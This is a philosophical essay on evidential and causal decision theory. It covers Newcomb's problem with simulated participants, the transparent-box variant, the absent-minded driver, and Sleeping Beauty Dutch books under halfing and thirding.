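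The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, accepts that inclinations can have this effect. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, participants believed that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Ahmed suggests they thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, EDT would agree with CDT, and the participants were not facing a genuine Newcomb's problem. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants believed the program worked this way.

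Ahmed denies that the tickle defence works in general. You and another prisoner might share what he calls a "chancy mechanism of deliberation". Even if you knew your beliefs, desires and inclinations, you could not predict what such a mechanism would lead you to choose. You find that out only by deciding, so your decision remains evidence about the other prisoner's.

This reply is persuasive for someone whose deliberation can overturn an inclination, but it concerns whether your choice is evidence about the *other* participant's choice, not whether it is evidence about *which* participant you are. Both cases in the table of 10,000 people fit Ahmed's description, since the two participants usually agree even when they act against their shared inclination, but neutrality holds in only one of them. Noticing your inclination doesn't help in the case where neutrality fails, because both participants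 have the same inclination and the imbalance arises afterwards.

### Uneven credence when the choices differ

You could keep equal accuracy by giving up equal credence in being real or simulated in worlds where the two participants choose differently. Neal's equations specify the accuracy separately for when you are real and when you are simulated, but they don't specify how likely you are to be real in a world with mismatched choices. Let d be your credence that you will take one box. His equations are consistent for any d, provided that in every mismatched world your credence that you are the participant who takes one box is d.

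With d = 0.9 and R = 0.99, the probability that only the real participant takes one box and you are real is 0.0045, while the probability that only the real participant takes one box and you are simulated is 0.0005. So if only the real participant takes one box, you think you are nine times as likely to be real as simulated. Your credence in being real is still 1/2 whichever option you take, and Neal's figure of $989,010 is exact.

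This pattern of credences is hard to justify. The other participant has the same inclination as you and the same reason to expect to act on it. In every mismatched world one of you takes one box and the other takes two, so if each bets on being the one-boxer, exactly one wins. A defender could reply that Elga's indifference principle applies only to people whose states feel the same, and that two people about to choose differently may already have different thoughts. But that would only make unequal credences permissible, without explaining why they should match your confidence in your own choice.

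These credences may also conflict with the predictor's record. If you ignore which participant you are, they imply that the predictor is right about 99.4% of real one-boxers and 95.2% of real two-boxers. Suppose instead the record shows 99% for both groups, *a* is 0.9, and you divide your credence evenly whenever the choices match. Neutrality then requires you to be certain that you are real in every world where the choices differ, even though each of those worlds also contains a simulated participant.

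### Exact copies

With an exact copy there are no mismatches to balance, so neutrality holds for any *a* between zero and one. It also holds when the accuracies are equal but below one, provided the only mistakes are a careless assistant's random errors.

A predictor could copy an artificial intelligence exactly, but Neal treats this as a separate problem because the standard one concerns human beings. He also declines to consider a perfect predictor in the standard problem, partly because it is hard to see how a participant could be certain it was perfect.

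The same worry about certainty applies to programs. Suppose you are a program that is 99.99% confident of taking one box, and you think there is a 0.01% chance that a hardware fault will make the copy choose differently from the original, whichever choice the original makes. If you take two boxes, a fault in the copy is about as likely an explanation as an unexpected choice by the original, so your credence in being real falls to about 1/3. Making the copy more accurate preserves neutrality only if a mismatch remains much less likely than your making the choice you didn't expect.

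### Declining to predict your own choice

Some philosophers would reject *a* because they think you shouldn't assign probabilities to the options you are choosing between. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this view and attributes a similar one to Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose you prefer taking one box and someone offers you a bet that pays $100 if you do. You can accept the bet and then take one box, so you should be willing to pay up to $100 for it. If your credences match the odds at which you would bet, you must be certain that you will take one box. Taking two is then no longer a real possibility for you, so you have nothing left to decide.

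Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that your willingness to accept a bet together with the act it concerns doesn't show what you would pay for the bet alone. Levi replies that if you price the bet alone, you are treating your act as outside your control, and so you are not deliberating about it. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief, and that any plausible account of free agency must let people have beliefs about what they will do. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the main arguments against having credences about your own acts and suggests several uses for them.

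If Levi and Spohn are right, the proof that *a* must be 1/2 cannot start. You could still do Neal's calculation under EDT, because every probability in it is conditional on your taking one box or two. You could treat those conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional ones.

However, you would also have to give up your credences about the other participant. That person's choice isn't yours to make, so Levi's argument gives you no reason to avoid predicting it. But suppose you are 89.2% confident that the other participant will take one box, and you believe that the two of you match 99% of the time whichever option you take. Then you are 90% confident that you will take one box yourself. To avoid a credence about your own choice, you would have to ignore even a record of how often people like you take one box. Neal can't easily accept this, since in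 his impersonal Newcomb problem he tells you to set your credence that you will take one box to the proportion of people who do.

Levi claims only that credences about your own options are useless while you deliberate, not that they are incoherent. Joyce agrees that they play no part in justifying what you do. Here that is true under CDT, but not under EDT if you value being real, assume equal accuracy for both choices, and give equal credence to being real and being simulated. Suppose R is 0.99 and you are almost sure you will take both boxes, so that *a* is 0.001. Taking one box would then lower your credence in being real from about 0.5 to 0.083. If being real is worth more than about $2.37 million to you, taking both boxes is the better choice under EDT. If you had been equally sure that you would take one box, taking one would be better.

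## Cases in which the choice does reveal which participant you are

In most of the examples so far, your choice was evidence about who you were because the real and simulated participants sometimes chose differently. Your choice can also reveal who you are when the simulation is an exact copy, if the simulation's choice determines what the real participant sees, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

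### A box you can see into

In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, one box holds $1,000, the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you can see into both. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box if you saw it full. Suppose it makes this prediction by running an exact simulation of you and showing the simulated participant a full box.

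You look and see $1,000,000. Your credence in being real should then depend on what you do:

- If you take one box, the simulated participant does too, so the predictor fills the real box and the real participant also sees the million. Two participants see what you see, and one of them is real.
- If you take both, the simulated participant does too, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. Only the simulated participant ever sees a full box.

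Given that you see a full box, Pr(W given D₁) is 1/2 and Pr(W given D₂) is 0, so if you take both boxes, you can be certain that you are the simulation.

Under EDT you should take one box. If you do, the real participant gets $1,000,000 whichever participant you are. If you take both, the real participant finds an empty box and gets at most $1,000. The calculation is quite different for someone who is sure of being real:

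| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| You might be the simulation | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| You are sure that you are real | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The second row gives the usual analysis. Arbital explains that an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes because they can already see the million, so taking one box can't give them any more good news about it. Neal reports that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely accept this answer, though he suspects the agreement isn't complete.

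If you are sure of being real and the predictor is infallible, taking both boxes after seeing the million has probability zero, so EDT doesn't assign it a value. Arbital avoids this by stipulating that the predictor could be wrong. If you might be the simulation, this stipulation is unnecessary, because a simulated participant can see a full box and take both boxes.

A causal decision theorist should also take one box. Let c be the probability, before anyone looks into the boxes, that you would take one box on seeing it full. Once you see the million, your credence in being real is c/(1 + c) under thirding and c/2 under halfing. With c = 1/2, these are 1/3 and 1/4, and neither can exceed 1/2. Taking one box costs $1,000 if you are real. If you are simulated, it gains $999,000, assuming that the real participant would take one box on seeing it full and both otherwise. The expected advantage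 is therefore at least $499,000. A plan to take both boxes is self-defeating, because the more certain you are that you would carry it out, the more certain you should be, on seeing a full box, that you are the simulation.

Arbital uses the transparent Newcomb problem as an objection to evidential decision theory. Evidential decision theorists often point out that one-boxers get rich in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but in the transparent version the theorists themselves take both boxes and get $1,000. If they might be simulations, they take one box and get the million. The objection therefore works only if the predictor doesn't simulate you, or if you could tell its simulations apart from yourself.

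The result doesn't require the simulation to be an exact copy. Suppose there are 20,000 real participants, each simulated once, half of whom would take one box on seeing it full, and that 100 simulations in each half choose differently from the original. All 20,000 simulated participants see a full box, and 10,000 of them take both. Only 10,000 real participants see a full box, and 100 of them take both. Your credence in being real is then 9,900/19,900, or about 0.497, if you take one box, and 100/10,100, or about 0.01, if you take both. Errors are equally common in both directions. That was enough for neutrality when the box was closed, but it isn't enough here, because almost none of the real participants who would take both boxes see a full one. Under EDT, taking both is worth about $10,900, compared with just over $1,000,000 for taking one.

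The forum post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* questions whether you could be the simulation. To predict you, the simulation only has to make the same decisions, and it could lack everything else that makes you who you are. On this view, you need a reason to read "you see a full box" as "you or a simulation of you sees a full box." A reader replied that a simulation that makes all the same relevant decisions is pretty much you. But the argument here also requires that you can't tell from your own experience which participant you are.

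### Simulating one state of the box or both

The predictor could also show the simulated participant an empty box, or run two simulations and show a full box in one and an empty box in the other. Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, compares these methods for people with four different policies. One-boxers always take one box and two-boxers always take both, whatever they see. Conformists take one box if they see that it is full and both if they see that it is empty. Rebels do the reverse. If the two simulated participants choose differently, the predictor needs a default for whether to fill the box, and Drescher finds it more natural to leave it empty.

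With exact copies, your credence in being real when you see a full box should be as follows:

| Your policy | Predictor simulates only a full box | Predictor simulates only an empty box | Predictor simulates both, with empty as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two-boxer | 0 | You never see a full box | 0 |
| Conformist | 1/2 | You never see a full box | 0 |
| Rebel | 0 | 1 | 0 |

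If the predictor simulates only an empty box, then anyone who sees a full one is real. Once you see the million, your choice gives you no further evidence about which participant you are. Under both theories you should take both boxes, and you lose nothing by doing so, because the predictor never simulated what you would do with a full box.

Neutrality fails in the same setup if you see an empty box. If you take only that box, the predictor fills the real one, so you must be the simulation. If you take both, the real box is empty too, and your credence in being real is 1/2. If only money matters, EDT and CDT both favour being a rebel, which means taking only the first box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. The real participant then finds a full box, takes both and leaves with $1,001,000.

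But suppose you also value being real at L. Under EDT, taking the single empty box is worth $1,001,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + L/2. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes both once L exceeds $2 million, and gives up a million dollars for a chance of being real that the choice cannot affect. When the predictor simulates only a full box, taking one box is instead the evidence that you are real, which adds L/2 to its advantage.

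When the predictor simulates both states, your choice doesn't fully determine your credence that you are real. If you see a full box and take it alone, you may be real if you are a one-boxer, but not if you are a conformist. The two policies differ only in what you would do with an empty box. Your credence also depends on what the predictor does when the simulations disagree. If it fills the box in that case, a rebel who sees a full box and takes both has a credence of 1/2 in being real.

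Drescher puts the probability of being simulated at 2/3 when there are two simulations. This is correct before you look into the box, but looking can change the probability. Drescher also considers a predictor who runs the second simulation only if the first one's choice doesn't fit the box it saw. If you are a one-boxer and don't know which state of the box is simulated first, then before you look, your credence that you are simulated should be 7/12 under halfing and 3/5 under thirding.

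She worries that a strong inclination to take one box might undermine itself. Someone with that inclination expects a full box, and seeing one might make them more confident of being real and so more tempted to take both boxes. But when the predictor simulates a full box, their credence in being real never rises above 1/2, and they would need a credence of about 0.999 to be tempted.

### The absent-minded driver

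A choice can also affect how many times you face it. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home (a payoff of 4), and the first leads to a disastrous area (0). If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel (1). He is so absent-minded that when he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

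Suppose first that he must do the same thing at both junctions. Exiting every time gives 0 and continuing every time gives 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

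They also notice that the reasoning is circular. If he is going to exit, he would have done so at the first junction, so that is where he must be. So the probability that he is at the first junction is 1 if he exits and 1/2 if he continues. The figure of 2 came from using 1/2 for both options, as if his choice were no evidence about where he was. An evidential decision theorist who uses the right probability for each option values exiting at 0 and continuing at 1, and therefore sticks to the plan.

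A causal decision theorist who expects to continue assigns probability 1/2 to being at each junction when he evaluates either option, and he would rather exit. But as he becomes more confident that he will exit, he also becomes more confident that he is at the first junction, where he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that in Savage's standard decision theory, the state of the world is independent of the act. Being at the second junction isn't such a state, since he can only get there by continuing at the first.

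### When the driver chooses at random

The driver can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, independently, his expected payoff is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

If the driver tosses a coin at each junction to decide whether to continue, his expected payoff is 1.25. The best probability of continuing is 2/3, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Suppose he adopts this probability and remembers that he has. Over 90 trips, he will on average exit at the first junction on 30, exit at the second on 20 and continue past both on 40.

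When a trip reaches both junctions, a thirder counts each arrival in full and a halfer counts each as half.

| | Exits at the first | Exits at the second | Continues at the first | Continues at the second | Credence in the first if he exits | Credence in the first if he continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Halfing | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

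For a thirder, the driver's act is no evidence about which junction he is at, because he exits a third of the time at each one. For a halfer, exiting raises the probability of the first junction from 2/3 to 3/4, while continuing lowers it to 3/5. The halfer gives more weight to an arrival that is the only one on its trip, and all such arrivals end in an exit, so exiting is evidence that the trip was short. Piccione and Rubinstein define both ways of assigning probabilities and find both reasonable, but don't commit to either.

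A driver who has credence 0.6 that he is at the first junction, and who assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other junction, finds the two options equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first junction and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A halfer who uses the probabilities in the table values exiting at only 1, and so would rather continue.

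In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox, because the driver's considerations in the bar and at a junction differ but don't conflict. They repeat in *The Forgetful Passenger* that, in general, a decision that is best when he plans is also best when he acts. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same result if the driver assumes that his choice now won't affect his behaviour at the other junction. They regard this as one of two plausible ways to reason. In the other, he expects to follow the rule he adopts now if he has to choose again.

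### What an act reveals and what a policy reveals

Even for a thirder, the driver's policy is evidence about where he is. If he continues with probability p, he reaches the second junction on a fraction p of his trips, so his credence in being at the first should be 1/(1 + p):

| Probability of continuing, p | Credence in being at the first junction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 |
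| 1 | 0.50 |

Learning his policy, p, changes these figures, but once he knows p, learning whether he exits or continues this time doesn't change them further.

Piccione and Rubinstein's objection to the best plan depends on this difference. Suppose the driver arrives at a junction with a credence of 0.6 that it is the first, and considers changing his probability of continuing for the rest of the trip. If he keeps his credence at 0.6, the best probability is 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8 instead of 1.6. But a driver who always followed that policy would have a credence of 0.75 that he was at the first junction, and at that credence the policy is worth only 1.5. The apparent gain comes from changing the policy without changing the credence, which depends on the policy.

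The only policy that passes their test is to continue with probability 4/9. From the bar, that is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan. They could reply that the driver has already reached the junction, and that a new policy can't change how he got there. That is a fair description of a driver who changes his mind just once. It doesn't fit someone who would have reasoned in the same way at the previous junction. (How an evidential decision theorist should compare whole policies depends on the choice between halfing and thirding.)

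An act can also be informative for a thirder who doesn't know his own policy. Suppose the driver sets out thinking that his probability of continuing, which is the same at both junctions, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. His credence in being at the first junction should then be about 0.85 if he exits and about 0.55 if he continues. Exiting is evidence that he usually exits, and drivers who usually exit seldom reach the second junction. The effect is strongest when both decisions must match, because the act then reveals the whole policy.

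### Three simulations and a majority vote

The distinction between acts and policies also matters in Neal's version with three simulations. In this version, the predictor follows the majority, and all four participants know that they each take one box with the same probability p. Your credence in being real is 1/4 whichever option you take.

Here the policy is neutral too. The predictor always runs three simulations, and everyone sees the same closed box, so learning that p was 0.9 or 0.1 would not change how confident you are of being real. If you didn't know your policy, your act would be evidence about what the others do, but not about which of the four you are.

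To find the best p, Neal first takes the view of an outside observer. Two or three of the simulated participants take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real participant expects q × $1,000,000 from the opaque box and (1 − p) × $1,000 from the transparent one. As p rises, the first amount increases at a rate of $6,000,000 × p(1 − p) and the second decreases at a rate of $1,000. These rates are equal when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, and the solution that maximizes the expected total is p ≈ 0.999833. The best policy is therefore to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times.

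Randomising helps because you still get the million if only one simulated participant takes both boxes, since the other two outvote it, and you gain $1,000 if the real participant takes both. At the best p, the chance that two or more simulated participants take both boxes is less than one in ten million, and the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if everyone always took one box.

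The participants themselves will not regret using this probability. If you take one box instead of both, you lose $1,000 if you are real. If you are simulated, you gain $1,000,000, but only when the other two simulations are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected difference is

−1/4 × $1,000 + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of p. EDT and CDT agree here because you already know the policy, so your act gives you no further evidence about the other participants.

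Neal points out that the solution is also stable. If everyone used p = 0.9999, splits would be so rare that taking both boxes would be better by about $100, and you would want to lower p. If everyone used p = 0.999, taking one box would be better by about $1,250, and you would want to raise it.

Always taking both boxes is also a stable policy. If everyone follows it, the other two simulations never split, so your vote makes no difference and taking one box loses an expected $250. Participants then have no reason to change, even though the real one leaves with only $1,000. They would have a reason to only if p rose above 0.000167, the other solution of the equation. Checking each act while holding the policy fixed therefore shows only whether the policy is stable. To find out whether it is good, you have to compare it with other policies, as the outside observer does.

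Building on Piccione and Rubinstein, Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of the favourable result. When every dependence on your behaviour comes from exact copies who randomise independently, a causal decision theorist can always accept the policy that is best in advance under thirding. They allow that other policies may pass the same test. In one of their examples, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, who will wake and decide twice. Dorothea can model her twin as running three simulations of her at each waking and usually following the majority. There are then six simulations and one actual Dorothea, so her credence in being the actual one is 1/7.

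Neal argues that the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes one choice. This is right about individual acts, since randomising helps only if the participants sometimes act differently. But someone who thinks that a single decision governs every copy could say that you are deciding on the probability p. The best value of p is the same on this view, and all four participants share it.

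### Which choices affect neutrality

In the transparent problem and the driver's problem, neutrality fails because the choice affects which copies exist or what they see. In general, a thirder finds the probability that you are real by dividing the expected number of real participants who have your evidence and choose as you do by the expected number of all participants, real or simulated, who do. With a closed box and one exact copy, this probability is 1/2 whichever option you choose. If the predictor simulates you seeing a full box, and you take both boxes after seeing one, the probability that you are real is zero because no real participant sees a full box and takes both.

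The rule also explains why an act can affect who exists without revealing which participant is acting. When the driver knows that he continues with probability 2/3, exiting at the first junction prevents him from reaching the second. But if he is at the second junction, he got there through an earlier random choice that is independent of his present one. His present act would be evidence about the earlier one only if something connected the two, such as a shared policy he didn't know or a requirement that they match.

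Your choice can reveal which participant you are even if the opaque box is closed. Suppose the predictor simulates you exactly and sends the real participant home without a game if the simulation takes both boxes. The real participant then gets to choose only if the simulation took only the opaque box, and will make the same choice. If you take both boxes, you must be the simulation, and the real participant gets nothing. Neal sets aside the more extreme possibility that there is no real participant and no money. His calculation also requires that the real participant gets a turn whatever the simulation chose.

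## What the constraint does and does not do for the coherence of evidential decision theory

A decision theory can be coherent in at least three senses:

- Its credences obey the laws of probability.
- It favours the policy with the highest ex ante value, meaning the highest expected payoff as judged before the situation begins.
- Nobody can make a Dutch book against the people who follow it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss.

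You don't need evidence-neutrality for consistent probabilities. In the biased simulation, your choice is evidence about who you are, but your credences still obey the laws of probability and you can apply EDT to them without contradiction. Adding neutrality can create an inconsistency, as it did for someone who was confident of their own choice, expected the same imperfect accuracy for both choices and divided their credence evenly in every possible world.

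Neutrality helps more with the choice of policy, because it stops evidential decision theorists from giving up money for evidence of being real. But even with neutrality, they can favour the wrong policy and accept bets that guarantee a loss. Whether this happens depends partly on how they divide their credence between worlds with different numbers of participants.

### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

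The coin-tossing predictor imagined by Cooper and colleagues shows the problem. This predictor fills the opaque box at random on heads and follows a simulation of you on tails. Suppose again that the simulation is an exact copy. Let K be the amount in the transparent box and M the amount that may be in the opaque one. Before the coin toss, the two policies are worth:

- always take one box: 1/2 × M/2 + 1/2 × M = 3M/4
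- always take both: K + 1/2 × M/2 = K + M/4

Taking one box is therefore the better policy when K is below M/2. With the usual prizes, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000.

Now suppose you are facing the boxes. As before, your choice doesn't tell you whether you are real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails. Let t be your credence in tails. Under EDT, the options are worth:

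- one box: (1 − t) × M/2 + t × M
- both boxes: K + (1 − t) × M/2

Taking one box is better if K is below t × M, where t is the probability of tails. The break-even value of K is M/2 for halfers, who set t at 1/2, and 2M/3 for thirders, who set it at 2/3.

Under CDT, taking one box gains M if you are simulated and costs K if you are real. On halfing, the probability that you are simulated is 1/4, so you take one box if M/4 is more than 3K/4, that is, if K is less than M/3. On thirding, the probability is 1/3, so you take one box if K is less than M/2.

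| You take one box if K is below | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | M/2 | 2M/3 |
| CDT | M/3 | M/2 |

EDT agrees with the best policy if you are a halfer, and CDT agrees with it if you are a thirder. The other two combinations can lose money. If M is $1,000,000 and K is $600,000, an evidential thirder takes one box, a policy worth $750,000 on average, although taking both is worth $850,000. If K is instead $400,000, a causal halfer takes both boxes, a policy worth $650,000 on average, although taking one is worth $750,000. With the usual prizes, where K is only $1,000, all four combinations favour one box.

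A causal decision theorist might object to the standard of comparison. Cooper and colleagues evaluate a policy by conditioning on your having it, as an evidential decision theorist would. They mention a predictor who works from your DNA at birth. In that case, if you judge policies causally at any time after your birth, taking both boxes is best, because the policy you adopt can't affect the prediction. The objection has less force in the coin example. If you settled on a policy before the predictor examined you, that policy would help cause the simulation's choice, so someone judging causally at that time would also set the break-even point at M/2.

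### Counting the same gain twice

If the coin lands heads, the policy of taking one box costs K. If it lands tails, the policy gains M − K, because the simulation's choice adds M and the real participant's choice gives up K. The coin is fair, so these two amounts count equally in determining the best policy.

An evidential halfer does this directly by giving each outcome of the coin a weight of 1/2 and letting their choice stand for both choices on tails.

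A causal thirder reaches the same balance differently. They count only the effect of their own choice, but tails has two positions, each with a weight of 1/3. One contributes a gain of M and the other a loss of K, for a total of 1/3 × (M − K). Heads contributes a loss of 1/3 × K.

An evidential thirder allows for the copy twice, by treating their own choice as settling both choices on tails and by doubling the weight of tails because it contains two participants. The gain of M − K therefore counts twice as much as the loss on heads. A causal halfer never allows for the copy, so the gain counts half as much as it should.

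Extra simulations make the errors larger. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs nine exact simulations and follows one at random. The best policy is unchanged. But an evidential thirder now gives tails a credence of 10/11 and takes one box when K is below about $909,000. A causal halfer takes one box only when K is below about $91,000. When K is $900,000, the evidential thirder loses an average of $400,000 compared with the best policy. Neutrality still holds, because all ten participants on tails choose alike.

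The predictor could also be right 75% of the time without varying the number of participants. Suppose it always runs one exact simulation but does the opposite of what the simulation indicates in a random quarter of cases. You are then equally likely to be real or simulated under both halfing and thirding, and the break-even point is M/2 under both EDT and CDT. The break-even point for an evidential thirder or a causal halfer would therefore depend on how the predictor errs, even though each policy pays the same on average under both methods.

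This is also why Neal's main case avoids the problem. Every world in it contains two participants, so with an exact copy, counting both choices doubles the advantage of taking one box without changing which option is better. An evidential decision theorist who agrees with Neal that the case for thirding is conclusive would face the problem only when the number of participants varied.

### Bets against the wrong combinations

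Briggs (2009) finds the same pairing in Sleeping Beauty's bets in "Putting a Value on Beauty", a chapter of *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, which matches the structure of the coin-tossing predictor case. Her bets become bets for participants if the simulated participant's winnings and losses go to the real one.

A set of bets doesn't count as a Dutch book if it works only by deceiving the agent. Briggs gives the example of a bookmaker who sells you a bet on rain if it is going to stay dry and a bet on dry weather if it is going to rain. You lose either way, but you wouldn't have bought the bet if you had known how the bookmaker chose it. A bookmaker who deals fairly with Beauty must therefore offer her the same bet at all the wakings she can't tell apart.

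Two sets of bets meet this condition. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one in 2004, and Briggs devised the other:

| | Hitchcock's bets: heads | Hitchcock's bets: tails | Briggs's bets: heads | Briggs's bets: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 | +$15 | −$15 |
| Each waking | +$10 | −$10 | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to each bet, so a bet with an expected value of zero becomes worth taking. The Sunday bets are then acceptable to everyone, since Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 before she goes to sleep.

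A causal halfer also accepts Hitchcock's second bet, which has an expected value of 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $10 = $0 at each waking, and so is sure to lose money. An evidential halfer refuses the bet because accepting it now is evidence of accepting it at the other waking too, which makes the loss on tails $20 and the expected value 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5.

An evidential thirder is vulnerable to Briggs's bets. Accepting the second bet means losing $20 on heads and winning $5 twice on tails, so its expected value for the evidential thirder is −1/3 × $20 + 2/3 × $10 = 0. A causal thirder counts only one of the wins, gets an expected value of about −$3.33, and refuses.

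In these calculations, Briggs assumes that accepting a bet gives Beauty no evidence about the coin. This is close to evidence-neutrality, although it concerns what the world is like, not who or when you are. The assumption holds for both the evidential halfer, who avoids a sure loss, and the evidential thirder, who loses $5 whatever happens. Their results differ because they give different credences to tails.

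Briggs argues more generally that evidential halfers and causal thirders are immune to Dutch books. Suppose a world has prior probability c and contains n wakings, and a bet pays x at each. An evidential halfer gives the world a credence of c and expects n payments. A causal thirder expects one payment but gives the world a credence proportional to c × n. Both accept the bet if the sum of c × n × x over all the worlds is positive. Briggs compares them with an imaginary bettor who makes a single bet in each world that pays n × x, which is worth the same as n bets that each pay x. Briggs then relies on Paul Teller's proof that nobody can make a Dutch book against the imaginary bettor.

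### Which kind of halfing an evidential decision theorist needs

Halfers disagree about what Beauty should think if she learns that it is Monday. Lewis thought that her credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because she can rule out Tuesday, which was possible only on tails. Double halfers think it should stay at 1/2, as Briggs's Halfer Rule implies.

EDT doesn't protect Lewis's kind of halfer from a sure loss. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed this in 2008 with a pair of bets, one before Beauty sleeps and one after she learns that it is Monday. For example, a bookmaker could sell her a Sunday bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails, then a Monday bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Her credence in heads is 2/3 by then, so she finds the Monday bet fair, but together the bets lose her $5 whichever way the coin landed. Beauty bets only once after learning the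 day, so evidential and causal decision theorists value that bet the same way. A halfer who is told "you are the real participant" by the coin-tossing predictor would be open to the same kind of loss.

The pairing with halfing also makes EDT depend on an unpopular answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, gives a new argument against Lewis's view. In the argument, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads while she is dreaming. Learning that she has been woken that day should then lower this credence, because there are more days on which she could be woken if the coin lands tails. The argument uses only principles that followers of Lewis accept, so double halfers may be able to reject one of them. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, defends thirding as consistent with standard principles of rationality and not vulnerable to Dutch books that play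 out over time. Briggs's bets suggest that only thirders who evaluate their bets causally are immune to such Dutch books.

Briggs also objects that irrelevant details can change the results of halfing. Suppose Beauty sees a piece of paper at each waking, red on one day and blue on the other, with a separate coin deciding which colour comes first. Under the Halfer Rule, seeing either colour lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, so she knows in advance that the paper will lower her credence. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/3 with or without the paper.

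### Conitzer's Dutch book

Different colours at different wakings cause a worse problem for EDT. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a variant in which Beauty always wakes twice, on Monday and Tuesday, and forgets the first waking. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

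The bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

- Bet 1, offered once before the experiment, costs $20 and pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
- Bet 2, offered whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, costs $24 and pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

If Beauty accepts every bet, she loses $2 in all four equally likely cases:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
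|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | Not offered | +$9 | +$9 | Not offered |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone should accept bet 1, which has an expected gain of $1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. She can rule out the case in which the rooms are black and then grey, and each of the other three now has a probability of 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because each remaining case has two wakings, exactly one of them in a white room. The probability that she sees both white and black is therefore 2/3.

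A causal decision theorist refuses bet 2 because its expected value is 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2. But the bet doesn't favour either colour, so an evidential decision theorist takes accepting it in the white room as strong evidence of accepting it in the black room. On that assumption, Beauty wins $9 twice if she sees both colours, and the bet's expected value is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason.

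Accepting bet 2 whenever it comes up has an ex ante value of −$3. It looks better from the white room because Beauty has ruled out the one case in which accepting in a black room costs her money, but still counts the cases in which accepting there makes her money.

Knowing on Sunday that she will accept bet 2 doesn't help her avoid a loss. Without bet 1, her expected loss is $3, and with it she is certain to lose $2, so bet 1 is still worth buying. She should even be willing to pay up to $3 on Sunday to have someone stop her from making the later bets.

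Conitzer explains the result in terms of two mistakes that normally cancel. As a causal thirder sees it, an evidential decision theorist counts the effect of an act several times in worlds with several similar wakings, and a halfer fails to give such worlds the extra credence they deserve. The mistakes cancel exactly if the wakings that are similar enough for one choice to be evidence about another are also the ones Beauty can't tell apart. The white and black rooms are similar, but she can tell them apart, so she makes the mistake about the value of her act without the compensating mistake about the worlds. Briggs's proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes.

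### Would neutrality block the bets?

Neutrality can hold in Conitzer's example, so a lack of it can't be Beauty's problem. If we treat Monday's waking as the real participant and Tuesday's as the simulated one, Beauty's credence in a white room that she is the real participant is 2/3. That credence is the same whether she accepts or refuses the bet, because she is equally likely to accept in any white room. The evidential calculation relies on this when it assigns each of the three cases a probability of 1/3 under both options.

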